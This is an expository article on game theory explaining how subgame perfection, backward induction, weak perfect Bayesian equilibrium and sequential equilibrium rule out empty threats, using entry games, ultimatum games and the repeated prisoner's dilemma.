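# How equilibrium concepts rule out empty threats, from finite game trees to general extensive forms

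## Threats in game trees and what Nash equilibrium leaves open

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers, called players, affect one another's results. Bonanno (2015) describes its non-cooperative branch as covering cases in which the players cannot sign binding contracts. The standard tool for predicting behaviour in these cases is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan.

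When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty, or non-credible, threat. This is a planned response, meant to deter a move, that would not be in the threatener's interest once the other player had made that move. If the other player avoids the move because of the threat, the threatener never has to carry it out, so the two plans can still form a Nash equilibrium. Since 1965, game theorists have developed a series of stricter equilibrium concepts to exclude empty threats. The first, from Reinhard Selten, requires the plans to be best responses in every subgame, which is roughly every part of the game that would make a game by itself.

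### Trees, information sets and strategies

The extensive form of a game is its rules: who can choose what, when, and knowing what. In a finite game it is a tree, which Kartik (2009) builds from a finite set of nodes in *Lecture Notes for 1st Year Ph.D. Game Theory*. One node, the root, has no predecessor, and every other node has exactly one immediate predecessor, so only one path leads from the root to each node. The game ends at a terminal node. At every other node one player moves, and each available action leads to a different next node. Payoffs are specified separately from the rules, as one number per player at each terminal node, and each player wants the highest expected payoff. If the game involves chance, such as dice or weather, Kartik adds an auxiliary player, "nature", who moves with fixed probabilities and has no payoffs.

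Players do not always see what happened before their turn. An information set is a set of decision nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. All the nodes in it must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell some of them apart by the actions available. A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node, as in chess, and imperfect information otherwise. Simultaneous moves count as imperfect information because one player moves first in the tree and the other player's nodes all go into one information set. Kartik also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own earlier decisions or anything they knew when they made them.

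A strategy for player $i$ is a complete plan, formally a function $s_i$ that assigns to each of the player's information sets $H$ one of the actions available at $H$. A player with $k$ information sets and $m_j$ actions at the $j$-th therefore has $m_1 m_2 \cdots m_k$ strategies. In Kartik's example, Anne and Bob each pick heads or tails. If they pick at the same time, Bob has two strategies. If Bob sees Anne's choice first, he still has only two actions but has four strategies, because each strategy must include a response to heads and a response to tails.

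A strategy must cover even the situations that it rules out itself. Kartik imagines someone walking north up Amsterdam Avenue in New York who intends to turn right at 118th Street. A full strategy must also name a choice at 119th Street and at 120th, which the walker will never reach. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, offers two interpretations of these extra choices. Take a game in which player 1 can end things at once or let player 2 move, after which player 1 may have to move again. Suppose her strategy is to end the game, and that it also names an action for her later turn. On one interpretation, the later action is what she would do if she failed by accident to end the game. On the other, it is her belief about what player 2 expects her to do. She needs this belief because deciding whether to let player 2 move requires predicting player 2's choice, which depends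 on that expectation.

A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Without chance moves, a profile determines a single path from the root to a terminal node. If the profile is an equilibrium, this is the equilibrium path, and all nodes not on it are off the equilibrium path. Threats work through what players plan to do off the path. These plans determine what each player would receive by deviating, though they don't affect the payoffs players actually receive.

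### Schelling on threats and commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of threats before anyone had a formal remedy for the empty ones. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) starts with threats that the speaker would have an incentive to carry out anyway, such as a threat to fight if attacked. Schelling later proposed calling these "warnings". The interesting case is a threat to do something that the threatener would have no reason to do, either before the event or after it, such as ramming a car that does not yield or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener still has a reason to become bound to carry out such a threat, because a threat that works never has to be fulfilled.

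In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes a threat from a plain commitment. A commitment fixes a course of action. Suppose a buyer who values a house at $20,000 agrees, in an enforceable bet with a third party, to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. A threat instead fixes a course of reaction, which Schelling calls "a commitment to a strategy for second move". The word "strategy" fits its technical sense well here, since the threatener names a response to each thing the other player might do.

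Naming the response is not enough to make a threat believable. If someone threatens to blow you both up unless you close the window, you will believe it only if they have somehow left themselves no choice. Schelling lists ways to do this, including staking one's reputation, handing the decision to an agent who is paid to punish, and driving too fast to stop. A real taste for revenge would also make the threat believable, but in a game tree that taste would show up in the payoffs, and the threat would then be a warning. We can therefore judge whether a threat is empty only if the payoffs are right.

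Schelling also rejected a view he found in Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions*, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener. In one of his examples, the threatened player gets 2 by ignoring the threat if the threatener backs down, 1 by giving in, and 0 if the threatener carries it out. The threatener, once ignored, gets 1 by backing down and 0 by carrying out the threat. Schelling then makes the threatener's loss much larger and finds that nothing changes, because only the order of the preferences matters. The threat still works if, and only if, the other player believes it.

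### The entry game

A market entry game shows how Nash equilibrium handles a threat of this kind. An entrant decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, the game ends with payoffs of (0, 2), the entrant's first. If it enters, the incumbent firm sees this and either accommodates, for payoffs of (1, 1), or fights a price war, for (−1, 0). Osborne teaches the same game with 1 added to each of the entrant's payoffs. This doesn't change any comparison between them, and it gives the entrant the same payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 as in Schelling.

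Each firm moves at only one node, so each has two strategies. Listing the payoffs for every pair of strategies gives the strategic form of the game, also called the normal form:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **In** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The incumbent's strategies are conditional. "Fight" means "fight if the entrant comes in", so both cells in the bottom row are the same.

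Player $i$'s payoff is $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ when $i$ uses strategy $s_i$ and the others use $s_{-i}$. A strategy $s_i$ is a best response to $s_{-i}$ if $u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$ for every strategy $s_i'$ of player $i$. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. The inequality is weak, so a player may be indifferent between the equilibrium strategy and another one.

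Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria. At (In, Accommodate) the entrant gets 1 and would get 0 by staying out, while the incumbent gets 1 and would get 0 by fighting. At (Out, Fight) the entrant gets 0 and would get −1 by going in, while the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans. The other two cells are not equilibria, because at (Out, Accommodate) the entrant would gain by going in, and at (In, Fight) either firm would gain by changing its strategy.

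The incumbent does not even have to be sure to fight. Players may randomise, either over whole strategies (a mixed strategy) or separately at each information set (a behavioural strategy). In finite games with perfect recall the two methods can produce the same outcomes, a result known as Kuhn's theorem, and for an incumbent with one decision they are the same thing. Let the incumbent fight with probability $q$ if entry occurs. Going in then gives the entrant

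$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2q.$$

Staying out gives 0, so Out is a best response exactly when $q \ge 1/2$. A threat of war with probability 1/2 is therefore enough to keep the entrant out, and every $q$ from 1/2 to 1 gives an equilibrium with the same outcome.

### Why the empty threat survives

If entry occurs, the incumbent will choose between 1 and 0, and fighting is the worse choice. To see how a plan to fight can still be a best response, let the entrant go in with probability $p$. The incumbent's expected payoff is

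$$2(1-p) + p(1-q) = 2 - p - pq.$$

The last term, $pq$, is the incumbent's expected loss from planning to fight. If $p$ is positive, however small, the incumbent does best with $q = 0$, and the threat disappears. If $p$ is exactly zero, the expected loss is zero for every $q$, so planning a price war is as good as any other plan. The threat keeps the entrant out, and because the entrant stays out, the incumbent loses nothing by making it. This circular reasoning is consistent with Nash equilibrium because each player evaluates a strategy by its expected payoff from the start of the game, and choices reached with probability zero don't affect that payoff.

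The same calculation shows that there are no other equilibria. If the entrant enters with any positive probability, the incumbent must accommodate for certain, and the entrant then enters for certain. So the equilibria are (In, Accommodate) and the family in which the entrant stays out and $q \ge 1/2$.

In larger games, Nash equilibrium can rule out very little. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) discusses the ultimatum game, in which player 1 claims a whole percentage $x$ of some good and player 2 either accepts, leaving the players with $x$ and $100 - x$, or rejects, leaving both with nothing. For every $x$ from 0 to 100, there is a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 claims $x$ and player 2 would accept that claim but reject any larger one. Player 1 cannot gain by claiming more, and planning to reject larger claims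 does not lower player 2's payoff, because player 1 never makes them. All 101 divisions of the good are therefore equilibrium outcomes, and most of them depend on threats that player 2 would regret carrying out.

### What the payoff table leaves out

Studying a dynamic game through its table is as old as game theory. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recalls that John von Neumann defined games in a general dynamic form in 1928 and then reduced them to a single stage where all players choose their strategies simultaneously. This reduction treats the players as if they chose once, in advance, and a strategic game, as Osborne puts it, "does not allow reevaluation of choices". The limitation is easy to miss because a strategy already specifies what a player would do in every situation.

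The table for the entry game gives some sign of the problem, because Accommodate weakly dominates Fight. It is better for the incumbent if the entrant goes in and equally good if the entrant stays out. Nash equilibrium permits weakly dominated strategies. Forbidding them would remove the threat in this game, but the table still would not show whether the incumbent ever gets a chance to change its mind.

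Suppose the incumbent must send sealed instructions to its sales staff before it learns whether the entrant has come in. The instructions are to fight or accommodate, and they matter only if entry occurs. In the tree, the incumbent now has a single information set with two nodes, one after In and one after Out. The payoff table is unchanged, but the incumbent can no longer choose its response after learning of entry. If it is certain that the entrant will stay out, it can send the order to fight and never have a reason to withdraw it. In the original game, the incumbent can still choose after it sees entry, and it would then accommodate. Any test that uses only the table must give the same result for both games.

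Schelling's commitments can be modeled with a third tree, in which the incumbent first announces a policy, publicly and irrevocably, and the entrant then responds. If the policy is to fight, the entrant would get −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 2. If the policy is to accommodate, the entrant enters and the incumbent gets 1. The incumbent therefore commits to fighting. The result is the same as in the (Out, Fight) equilibrium of the original game, but here the entrant has good reason to believe that entry would start a price war.

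Schelling represents a commitment that is less than absolute as a finite penalty for breaking one's word, subtracted from the payoffs. In the entry game, suppose the incumbent signs a contract to pay $c$ to a third party if it ever accommodates. After entry, it gets $1 - c$ from accommodating and 0 from fighting. If $c$ is greater than 1, it will fight, so the entrant stays out and the incumbent never pays. If $c$ is less than 1, it will accommodate anyway and lose $c$, so it would do better not to sign. Kartik notes that in non-cooperative theory the modeller has to write such possibilities into the game explicitly. A contract that the incumbent can sign therefore belongs in the tree, as a move before entry. If the tree has no such move, the incumbent chooses after entry between 1 for accommodating and 0 for fighting.

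## Best responses in every subgame

Once the entrant has come in, it has no moves left, and the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and 0 by fighting. Subgame perfection applies the Nash test to the incumbent's choice separately, as well as to the whole game. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, came to the idea while studying an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, in which demand responded to prices with a delay. He had run laboratory experiments on it in the early 1960s. The game was too difficult to analyse, he recalls in *Reinhard Selten*, an autobiographical essay written when he won the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, so he solved a simplified version. He found a natural equilibrium, but the game had many others, and he defined subgame perfection to describe what distinguished his. The paper appeared in German in 1965. He writes that he did not suspect people would quote it often, and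 almost exclusively for that definition.

Selten first called the concept "perfect". Ten years later he thought the word premature, because the definition did not deal with every difficulty in the unreached parts of a game. In his *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he gave the name "perfect" to a stricter concept and renamed the old one "subgame perfect".

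### What counts as a subgame

Take a decision node $x$ other than the root, together with everything that can follow it. In Bonanno's definition this part of the tree is a proper subgame if it meets two conditions:

1. The node $x$ is alone in its information set.
2. The part does not cut any information set. If it contains one node of an information set, it contains all of them.

The whole game also counts as a subgame, though not a proper one. Both conditions concern what the players know. If $x$ shared its information set with another node, the player moving at $x$ would not know that this part of the game had begun. If an information set had nodes both inside and outside this part, treating the part as a complete game would give the player moving at that set information they lack in the original game.

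For a strategy profile $s$ and a subgame $G$, let $s|_G$ be the choices that $s$ assigns to the information sets in $G$. The profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if $s|_G$ is a Nash equilibrium of $G$ for every subgame $G$. Written out, this means

$$u_i^G(s_i|_G,\, s_{-i}|_G) \;\ge\; u_i^G(t_i,\, s_{-i}|_G)$$

for every subgame $G$, every player $i$ and every strategy $t_i$ that $i$ could use in $G$, where $u_i^G$ is the expected payoff calculated from the start of $G$. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since the whole game is one of the subgames.

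The entry game has one proper subgame, which begins at the incumbent's node. If the incumbent fights with probability $q$, its payoff in this subgame is $1-q$, however unlikely entry was, so only $q=0$ is a best response. Requiring a best response there rules out (Out, Fight) and every other equilibrium in which the threat keeps the entrant out, leaving only (In, Accommodate).

In the version with sealed orders, the incumbent's two nodes form a single information set, so the game has no proper subgame and (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect. Both versions have the same payoff table, so the table alone doesn't determine which equilibria are subgame perfect. Selten drew the same conclusion in 1975, calling the normal form an inadequate representation of the extensive form for studying perfectness.

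### Backward induction

With perfect information every decision node starts a subgame, and we can find the subgame-perfect equilibria by working from the end of the tree to the root:

1. Choose a decision node whose actions all lead directly to terminal nodes.
2. Select an action that gives the player who moves there the highest payoff, and record it as part of that player's strategy.
3. Delete everything after the node and make it a terminal node, with the payoffs that the selected action leads to.
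4. Repeat until only the root remains.

In the entry game, we start at the incumbent's node, the only one where every move ends the game. Accommodating gives the incumbent 1 and fighting gives it 0, so we record Accommodate and replace the node with the payoffs (1, 1). The entrant now gets 1 from going in and 0 from staying out, so we record In.

Each round removes one decision node, and a finite list of payoffs always has a largest member, so the procedure always finishes. Every finite game with perfect information therefore has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies. If several actions tie for best at a node, the procedure can select any of them, and different selections may give different equilibria. Apt and Simon prove that the procedure, run in all possible ways, produces exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies. They also show that the equilibrium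 is unique if no player is indifferent between two endings that can still follow a node where that player moves.

When a player is indifferent between two moves, a game can have more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one of Bonanno's examples, player 1 chooses between $a$ and $b$. After $a$, player 2 chooses between payoffs of (2, 1) and (0, 0). After $b$, player 2 can end the game at (3, 1) or hand the move back to player 1, who then chooses between (1, 2) and (1, 0). Player 1 gets 1 either way at that last node. If she would choose (1, 2), player 2 will hand back the move, so she does better to start with $a$ and get 2. If she would choose (1, 0), player 2 will end the game at (3, 1), so she starts with $b$ and gets 3. Both combinations of choices are subgame perfect. Subgame perfection removes only threats that would lower the threatener's own payoff if carried out, so it allows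 player 1's threat to leave player 2 with 0.

Bonanno generalises the procedure to games in which players also move simultaneously. One finds a Nash equilibrium of a proper subgame that contains no smaller one, replaces the subgame with the equilibrium payoffs, and repeats these steps on the reduced game. Some subgames have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. An example is matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. But John Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, so every finite extensive game with perfect recall has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, possibly in behavioural strategies.

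### Dividing ten units

Suppose the players in the ultimatum game have 10 indivisible units to share, so the payoffs are $(x, 10-x)$ if player 2 accepts a claim of $x$. As in the version with percentages, every split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium in which player 2 would reject any larger claim.

In the subgame that follows a claim of 7, player 2 gets 3 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so the plan to reject is not a best response there. The same is true after every claim from 0 to 9. Player 2 is indifferent only after a claim of 10. Player 2 has 11 decision nodes and so $2^{11} = 2048$ pure strategies, but only two of them are best responses in every subgame. One is to accept every claim, in which case player 1 claims 10. The other is to reject only a claim of 10, in which case player 1 claims 9.

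Allowing the players to randomise changes the outcome little. If player 2 accepts a claim of 10 with probability $r$, player 1 expects $10r$ from claiming 10 and is sure to get 9 by claiming 9. Player 1 will therefore claim 10 if $r$ is above 0.9 and 9 if it is below. Player 2 never expects more than one unit in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the smaller the units, the less that is worth. In Apt and Simon's version with 100 units, player 1 claims 100 or 99.

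This depends on the payoffs being the units themselves. Bonanno gives an example with more realistic stakes, in which two partners, Amy and Beth, are dissolving a business worth $100,000. Amy can offer an even split or a 70–30 split in her own favour. If Beth refuses, they go to court, and after legal fees Amy will have $40,000 and Beth $20,000. If Beth cares only about her own money, she will accept $30,000, so Amy will offer the 70–30 split. But Beth may resent the uneven offer enough to prefer going to court. By backward induction, she then refuses the 70–30 split, so Amy offers the even one. Rejecting the uneven offer would cost Beth $10,000 in both cases, but her threat to do so is empty only if she cares just about her own money. So when people reject low offers in experiments, that alone does not show that they acted against their preferences.

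### Commitment as a change of the game

To keep its rival out, an incumbent has to change what it will want to do after entry. Suppose it can sign the earlier contract with a third party, which sets a penalty of 1.5 for accommodating, and the entrant sees whether it has signed. The tree now begins with the incumbent's decision whether to sign, and we can again work backward from the end.

If the incumbent has signed, accommodating after entry gives it $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and fighting gives 0, so it would fight. The entrant therefore stays out, and the incumbent gets 2. If the incumbent has not signed, the rest of the game is the original entry game, in which the entrant enters and the incumbent gets 1.

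The incumbent therefore signs, and on the equilibrium path it neither fights nor pays the 1.5. It still plans to fight, as in (Out, Fight), but fighting is now a best response in the subgame where it would have to carry out that plan.

The contract deters entry only if the incumbent can't get out of it. After entry, the third party receives nothing if the incumbent fights, so the incumbent could offer it 0.5 for a release and then accommodate. The incumbent and the third party would each end up with 0.5 instead of 0, and an entrant who foresees this deal will enter. If the deal is possible, the game tree should include it as a further move.

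The other assumption is that the entrant sees the contract. Suppose instead that the incumbent signs or declines in secret. The entrant then has one information set with two nodes, and neither node starts a subgame. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the incumbent still signs and the entrant stays out, because signing doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff if nobody enters. In another, the incumbent doesn't sign and the entrant comes in, because the incumbent facing entry gets 1 without the contract and 0 with it. Signing no longer guarantees that the entrant will stay out, since the entrant can't react to a signature it doesn't see.

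Firms can also commit themselves by investing. In an exercise by Bonanno, an incumbent builds a small or a large plant, and a potential entrant sees the plant and decides whether to pay an entry cost of $K$ million dollars. If it enters, the two firms simultaneously choose high or low output. Without entry, the incumbent earns $25 million with the small plant and $20 million with the large one, so building the large plant seems to waste $5 million.

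The output choices after entry form a subgame, and with each plant it has a single Nash equilibrium. With the small plant both firms choose low output and earn $10 million each, before the entry cost. With the large plant the incumbent prefers high output whatever the entrant does. The entrant then earns 5 and the incumbent 9. Replacing these subgames with their payoffs leaves a simple calculation:

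| Entry cost $K$ (millions) | After a small plant | After a large plant | Incumbent builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | entry, incumbent earns 10 | entry, incumbent earns 9 | small |
| Between 5 and 10 | entry, incumbent earns 10 | no entry, incumbent earns 20 | large |
| Above 10 | no entry, incumbent earns 25 | no entry, incumbent earns 20 | small |

In the middle range, the incumbent gives up 5 million of monopoly profit to make high output its best response to entry, which keeps the entrant out. With the small plant, the incumbent could also announce high output, but after entry it would earn 7 million by following through and 10 million by keeping output low.

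### Harsh punishments that are credible

A threat can be severe without being empty. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the repeated game, they play infinitely many rounds and observe all past choices. A payoff $t$ rounds ahead counts for $\delta^t$ of its value today, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor can represent patience or the probability that there will be another round.

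Suppose both players use grim trigger, meaning that each cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A subgame starts after every possible history of play, so there are infinitely many subgames to check. Under grim trigger, how the players act in a subgame depends only on whether the history before it contains a defection.

After a history with a defection, both players plan to defect in every remaining round. Neither can influence what the other will do, and each gets 1 per round by defecting but would get 0 in any round of cooperating, so defecting forever is a best response. More generally, Modica (2025) proves in a set of lecture notes that playing a Nash equilibrium of the single round after every history is subgame perfect in any repeated game, because today's choice does not affect the opponents' future play.

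After a history without a defection, a player who follows the strategy gets 2 in every round, worth

$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}.$$

Consider any plan that departs from this, and count from the round in which it first defects. The player gets 3 in that round. From then on the other player always defects, so the most that the deviator can get is 1 per round. The total is at most

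$$3 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is a best response if $2/(1-\delta) \ge 3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $2 \ge 3 - 2\delta$, or $\delta \ge 1/2$. A player who deviates gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. Those losses are worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ today, which is 1 at $\delta = 1/2$ and 9 at $\delta = 0.9$.

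The punishment also hurts the punisher, who gets 1 per round instead of the 2 that cooperation brought. But the punisher can't restore cooperation alone. While the other player defects, the punisher gets 1 by carrying out the punishment and 0 by abandoning it. The incumbent in the entry game, by contrast, gains by dropping its threat.

In grim trigger, a player's own defection also sets off the switch to permanent defection, and subgame perfection depends on this. Suppose instead that each player defects only in response to the *other* player's defections. These strategies still form a Nash equilibrium when $\delta \ge 1/2$, because the calculation on the equilibrium path is the same, but they are not subgame perfect. In the subgame after player 1 alone has defected, player 2 plans to defect forever. Player 1 plans to cooperate in the next round, since player 2 has not yet defected, and this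 yields 0 where defecting would yield 1.

The same argument works far beyond this game. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) is the classic source. In the version that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, take any Nash equilibrium of the single round and any combination of actions that gives every player strictly more. If the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium has them play that combination in every round, with permanent reversion to the Nash equilibrium as the punishment. If a player gets $c$ by cooperating, $d$ from the best one-round deviation and $n$ in the Nash equilibrium, the condition for that player is

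$$\delta \ge \frac{d-c}{d-n},$$

which here is $(3-2)/(3-1) = 1/2$. Punishments worse than the Nash equilibrium can be credible too, but they may require the punishers to do something costly. The strategies then have to give them a reason to do it, for instance by rewarding them afterwards.

The absence of a last round is essential in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they will defect in it whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies to Selten's chain-store game, in which a chain meets a different potential entrant in each of several towns, one after another. In Bonanno's two-town version, the chain earns $5 million in a town that nobody enters, $2 million where it accommodates an entrant and nothing where it fights one.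 Fighting in the first town would be worthwhile if it scared off the second entrant, since 0 + 5 is more than 2 + 2. But the chain will accommodate in the last town, where it has no later entrant to deter, so the second entrant comes in regardless. Fighting first would therefore earn the chain 0 + 2 rather than 2 + 2, so it accommodates in both towns.

Players can sometimes punish credibly even when they know which round is last. If the one-round game has two Nash equilibria, one better for both players than the other, they can reward cooperation with the better equilibrium and punish deviation with the worse one. Suppose each player gets 4 in the good equilibrium, 1 in the bad one, 5 if both cooperate, and at most 6 by deviating from cooperation. In a two-round game, the players can cooperate first, then play the good equilibrium if both cooperated and the bad one if not. Cooperating is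 worth $5 + 4\delta$ and deviating at most $6 + \delta$, so the plan is subgame perfect if $\delta \ge 1/3$.

In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, subgame perfection allows many outcomes. Defecting after every history is subgame perfect for every $\delta$, including values for which grim trigger is also subgame perfect. Subgame perfection also requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone in any subgame. After a defection under grim trigger, both players would do better if they returned to cooperating. If they could always agree to do so, players would expect to be forgiven for defecting, and the threat of permanent retaliation would no longer deter them.

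## Beliefs and best responses at information sets that start no subgame

Subgame perfection removes the incumbent's threat in the entry game only because the incumbent's node starts a subgame. Suppose now that the entrant has two ways of coming in, In1 and In2, and that the incumbent must respond before it can tell which one it faces:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
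| **In1** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **In2** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |

The incumbent has one information set with two nodes. Neither node is alone in the set, so neither starts a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. One of them is (Out, Fight), where the entrant would get −1 from either way in and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight, because entry never happens. Yet fighting is worse for the incumbent after both In1 and In2, so the threat is as empty as in the original game.

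Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, make this point with a game of the same shape. They then add a chance move that determines which way of entering is more profitable, and only the entrant sees the result. This version is hard to present in any form that has a useful subgame, so the best-response test has to apply at the information set itself.

### Beliefs and sequential rationality

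A player at an information set with several nodes generally cannot compare actions without beliefs about how likely each node is. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made these beliefs part of the solution. A belief system $\mu$ assigns to each information set $H$ a probability distribution over the nodes in $H$. Together with a profile of behavioural strategies $\sigma$, it forms an assessment $(\sigma, \mu)$.

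Let $u_i(\sigma \mid x)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff if play starts at node $x$ and follows $\sigma$ from there. The assessment is sequentially rational if

$$\sum_{x \in H} \mu(x)\, u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i} \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_{x \in H} \mu(x)\, u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i} \mid x)$$

for every player $i$, every information set $H$ at which $i$ moves, and every strategy $\sigma_i'$ of player $i$. The comparison covers the whole remaining plan and not just the next action. It also holds the other players' strategies fixed, so a player who finds that somebody has departed from $\sigma$ still expects everyone to follow it from now on.

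In the game with two ways in, let $\mu$ be the probability that the incumbent assigns to In2. Accommodating gives the incumbent $(1-\mu)\cdot 1 + \mu \cdot 1 = 1$ and fighting gives it 0, so accommodating is its best response for every $\mu$. The entrant then chooses In2, which gives it 2 rather than 0 or 1. This rules out the threat to fight without any assumption about which beliefs are reasonable.

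### A threat that rests on a belief

That was an easy case, because the incumbent's best action was the same at both nodes. Change the payoffs of In2:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In1** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **In2** | 0.5, 1 | −1.5, 2 |

One can think of In2 as a badly funded entry. A price war would drive the entrant out and restore the incumbent's old profit of 2. Fighting now gives the incumbent an expected payoff of $2\mu$ and accommodating still gives 1, so fighting is optimal exactly when $\mu \ge 1/2$. With such a belief, (Out, Fight) is sequentially rational. (In1, Accommodate) is also sequentially rational, with the incumbent certain that the entrant chose In1.

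An incumbent that thought it faced In2 would carry out this threat, so the threat isn't empty given that belief. But the belief is odd, because In1 gives the entrant 0.5 more than In2 whatever the incumbent does, so In1 strictly dominates In2. To go on fighting, the incumbent must think that an entrant who has unexpectedly come in probably chose the dominated action. Much of the theory after 1982 is about whether a player may hold such beliefs.

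### What Bayes' rule settles

The least that theorists usually ask is that beliefs agree with the strategies wherever the strategies determine them. Write $P_\sigma(x)$ for the probability that play under $\sigma$ reaches node $x$, and $P_\sigma(H)$ for the probability that it reaches the information set. Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu(x) = \frac{P_\sigma(x)}{P_\sigma(H)} \quad \text{whenever } P_\sigma(H) > 0.$$

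Graham (2011), in *Assessment Equilibria*, calls an assessment a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it satisfies this condition and is sequentially rational. At (In1, Accommodate) the rule gives $\mu = 0$. At (Out, Fight) both probabilities are zero, so the fraction is undefined and the incumbent may hold any belief.

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium restricts beliefs so little off the equilibrium path that it need not be subgame perfect. Suppose the entrant in the altered game decides in two steps, first choosing Out or In and then, after In, choosing In1 or In2. The incumbent sees that the entrant has come in but not whether it chose In1 or In2, and all payoffs are as before. The entrant's second decision now starts a subgame. In that subgame In1 is better for the entrant whatever the incumbent does, so the only Nash equilibrium is (In1, Accommodate), and subgame perfection requires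 the entrant to come in.

In one assessment, the entrant stays out but would choose In1 if it came in, and the incumbent would fight because it is certain that any entrant has chosen In2. Fighting is optimal given that belief. If the incumbent fights, In1 is better for the entrant than In2 (−1 against −1.5), and staying out is better than either. Bayes' rule doesn't apply at the incumbent's information set because play never reaches it. The assessment is therefore a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even though the incumbent's belief contradicts the entrant's plan to choose In1 if it comes in.

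Bonanno calls weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium "weak sequential equilibrium" and presents it as a first attempt, because such an equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also need not be a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the game where fighting is always worse, (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect but is not a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium under any belief.

### Kreps and Wilson's consistency

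Kreps and Wilson filled the gap by approximating the strategies with ones that reach every information set. A profile is completely mixed if it gives every action at every information set positive probability. Bayes' rule then determines every belief. An assessment $(\sigma, \mu)$ is consistent if there are completely mixed profiles $\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \dots$ such that

$$\sigma^k \to \sigma \quad \text{and} \quad \mu^k(x) = \frac{P_{\sigma^k}(x)}{P_{\sigma^k}(H)} \to \mu(x)$$

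for every information set $H$ and every node $x$ in it. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational. The profiles $\sigma^k$ only generate beliefs, and nobody's strategy has to be a best response to them.

In the two-step game, suppose that under $\sigma^k$ the entrant comes in with probability $\varepsilon_k$ and then picks In2 with probability $\delta_k$. The entrant plans to pick In1, so $\delta_k$ must go to zero. The probability the incumbent assigns to In2 is $\varepsilon_k \delta_k / \varepsilon_k = \delta_k$, which also goes to zero. The incumbent must therefore accommodate, which rules out the threat.

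In the one-step game the entrant chooses among Out, In1 and In2 at a single node. Let the probabilities of In1 and In2 be $a_k$ and $b_k$. Both go to zero, but nothing fixes their ratio, so the incumbent's belief that the entrant chose In2, $b_k/(a_k + b_k)$, can approach any number from 0 to 1. With $a_k = 1/k^2$ and $b_k = 1/k$ it is $k/(k+1)$, which approaches 1, so (Out, Fight) is a sequential equilibrium. Whether the threat survives therefore depends on whether the entrant chooses in one step or two, and it is hard to justify why that should matter to the incumbent. Hillas and Kohlberg give a similar pair of trees.

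Every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Consistency makes different players' beliefs compatible, because they all come from one sequence of strategy profiles, but its meaning has been disputed almost from the start. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, disproved Kreps and Wilson's claim that consistent beliefs are always structurally consistent, meaning that some single conjecture about the opponents' strategies would produce them. They also found that structural consistency conflicts with the spirit of sequential rationality.

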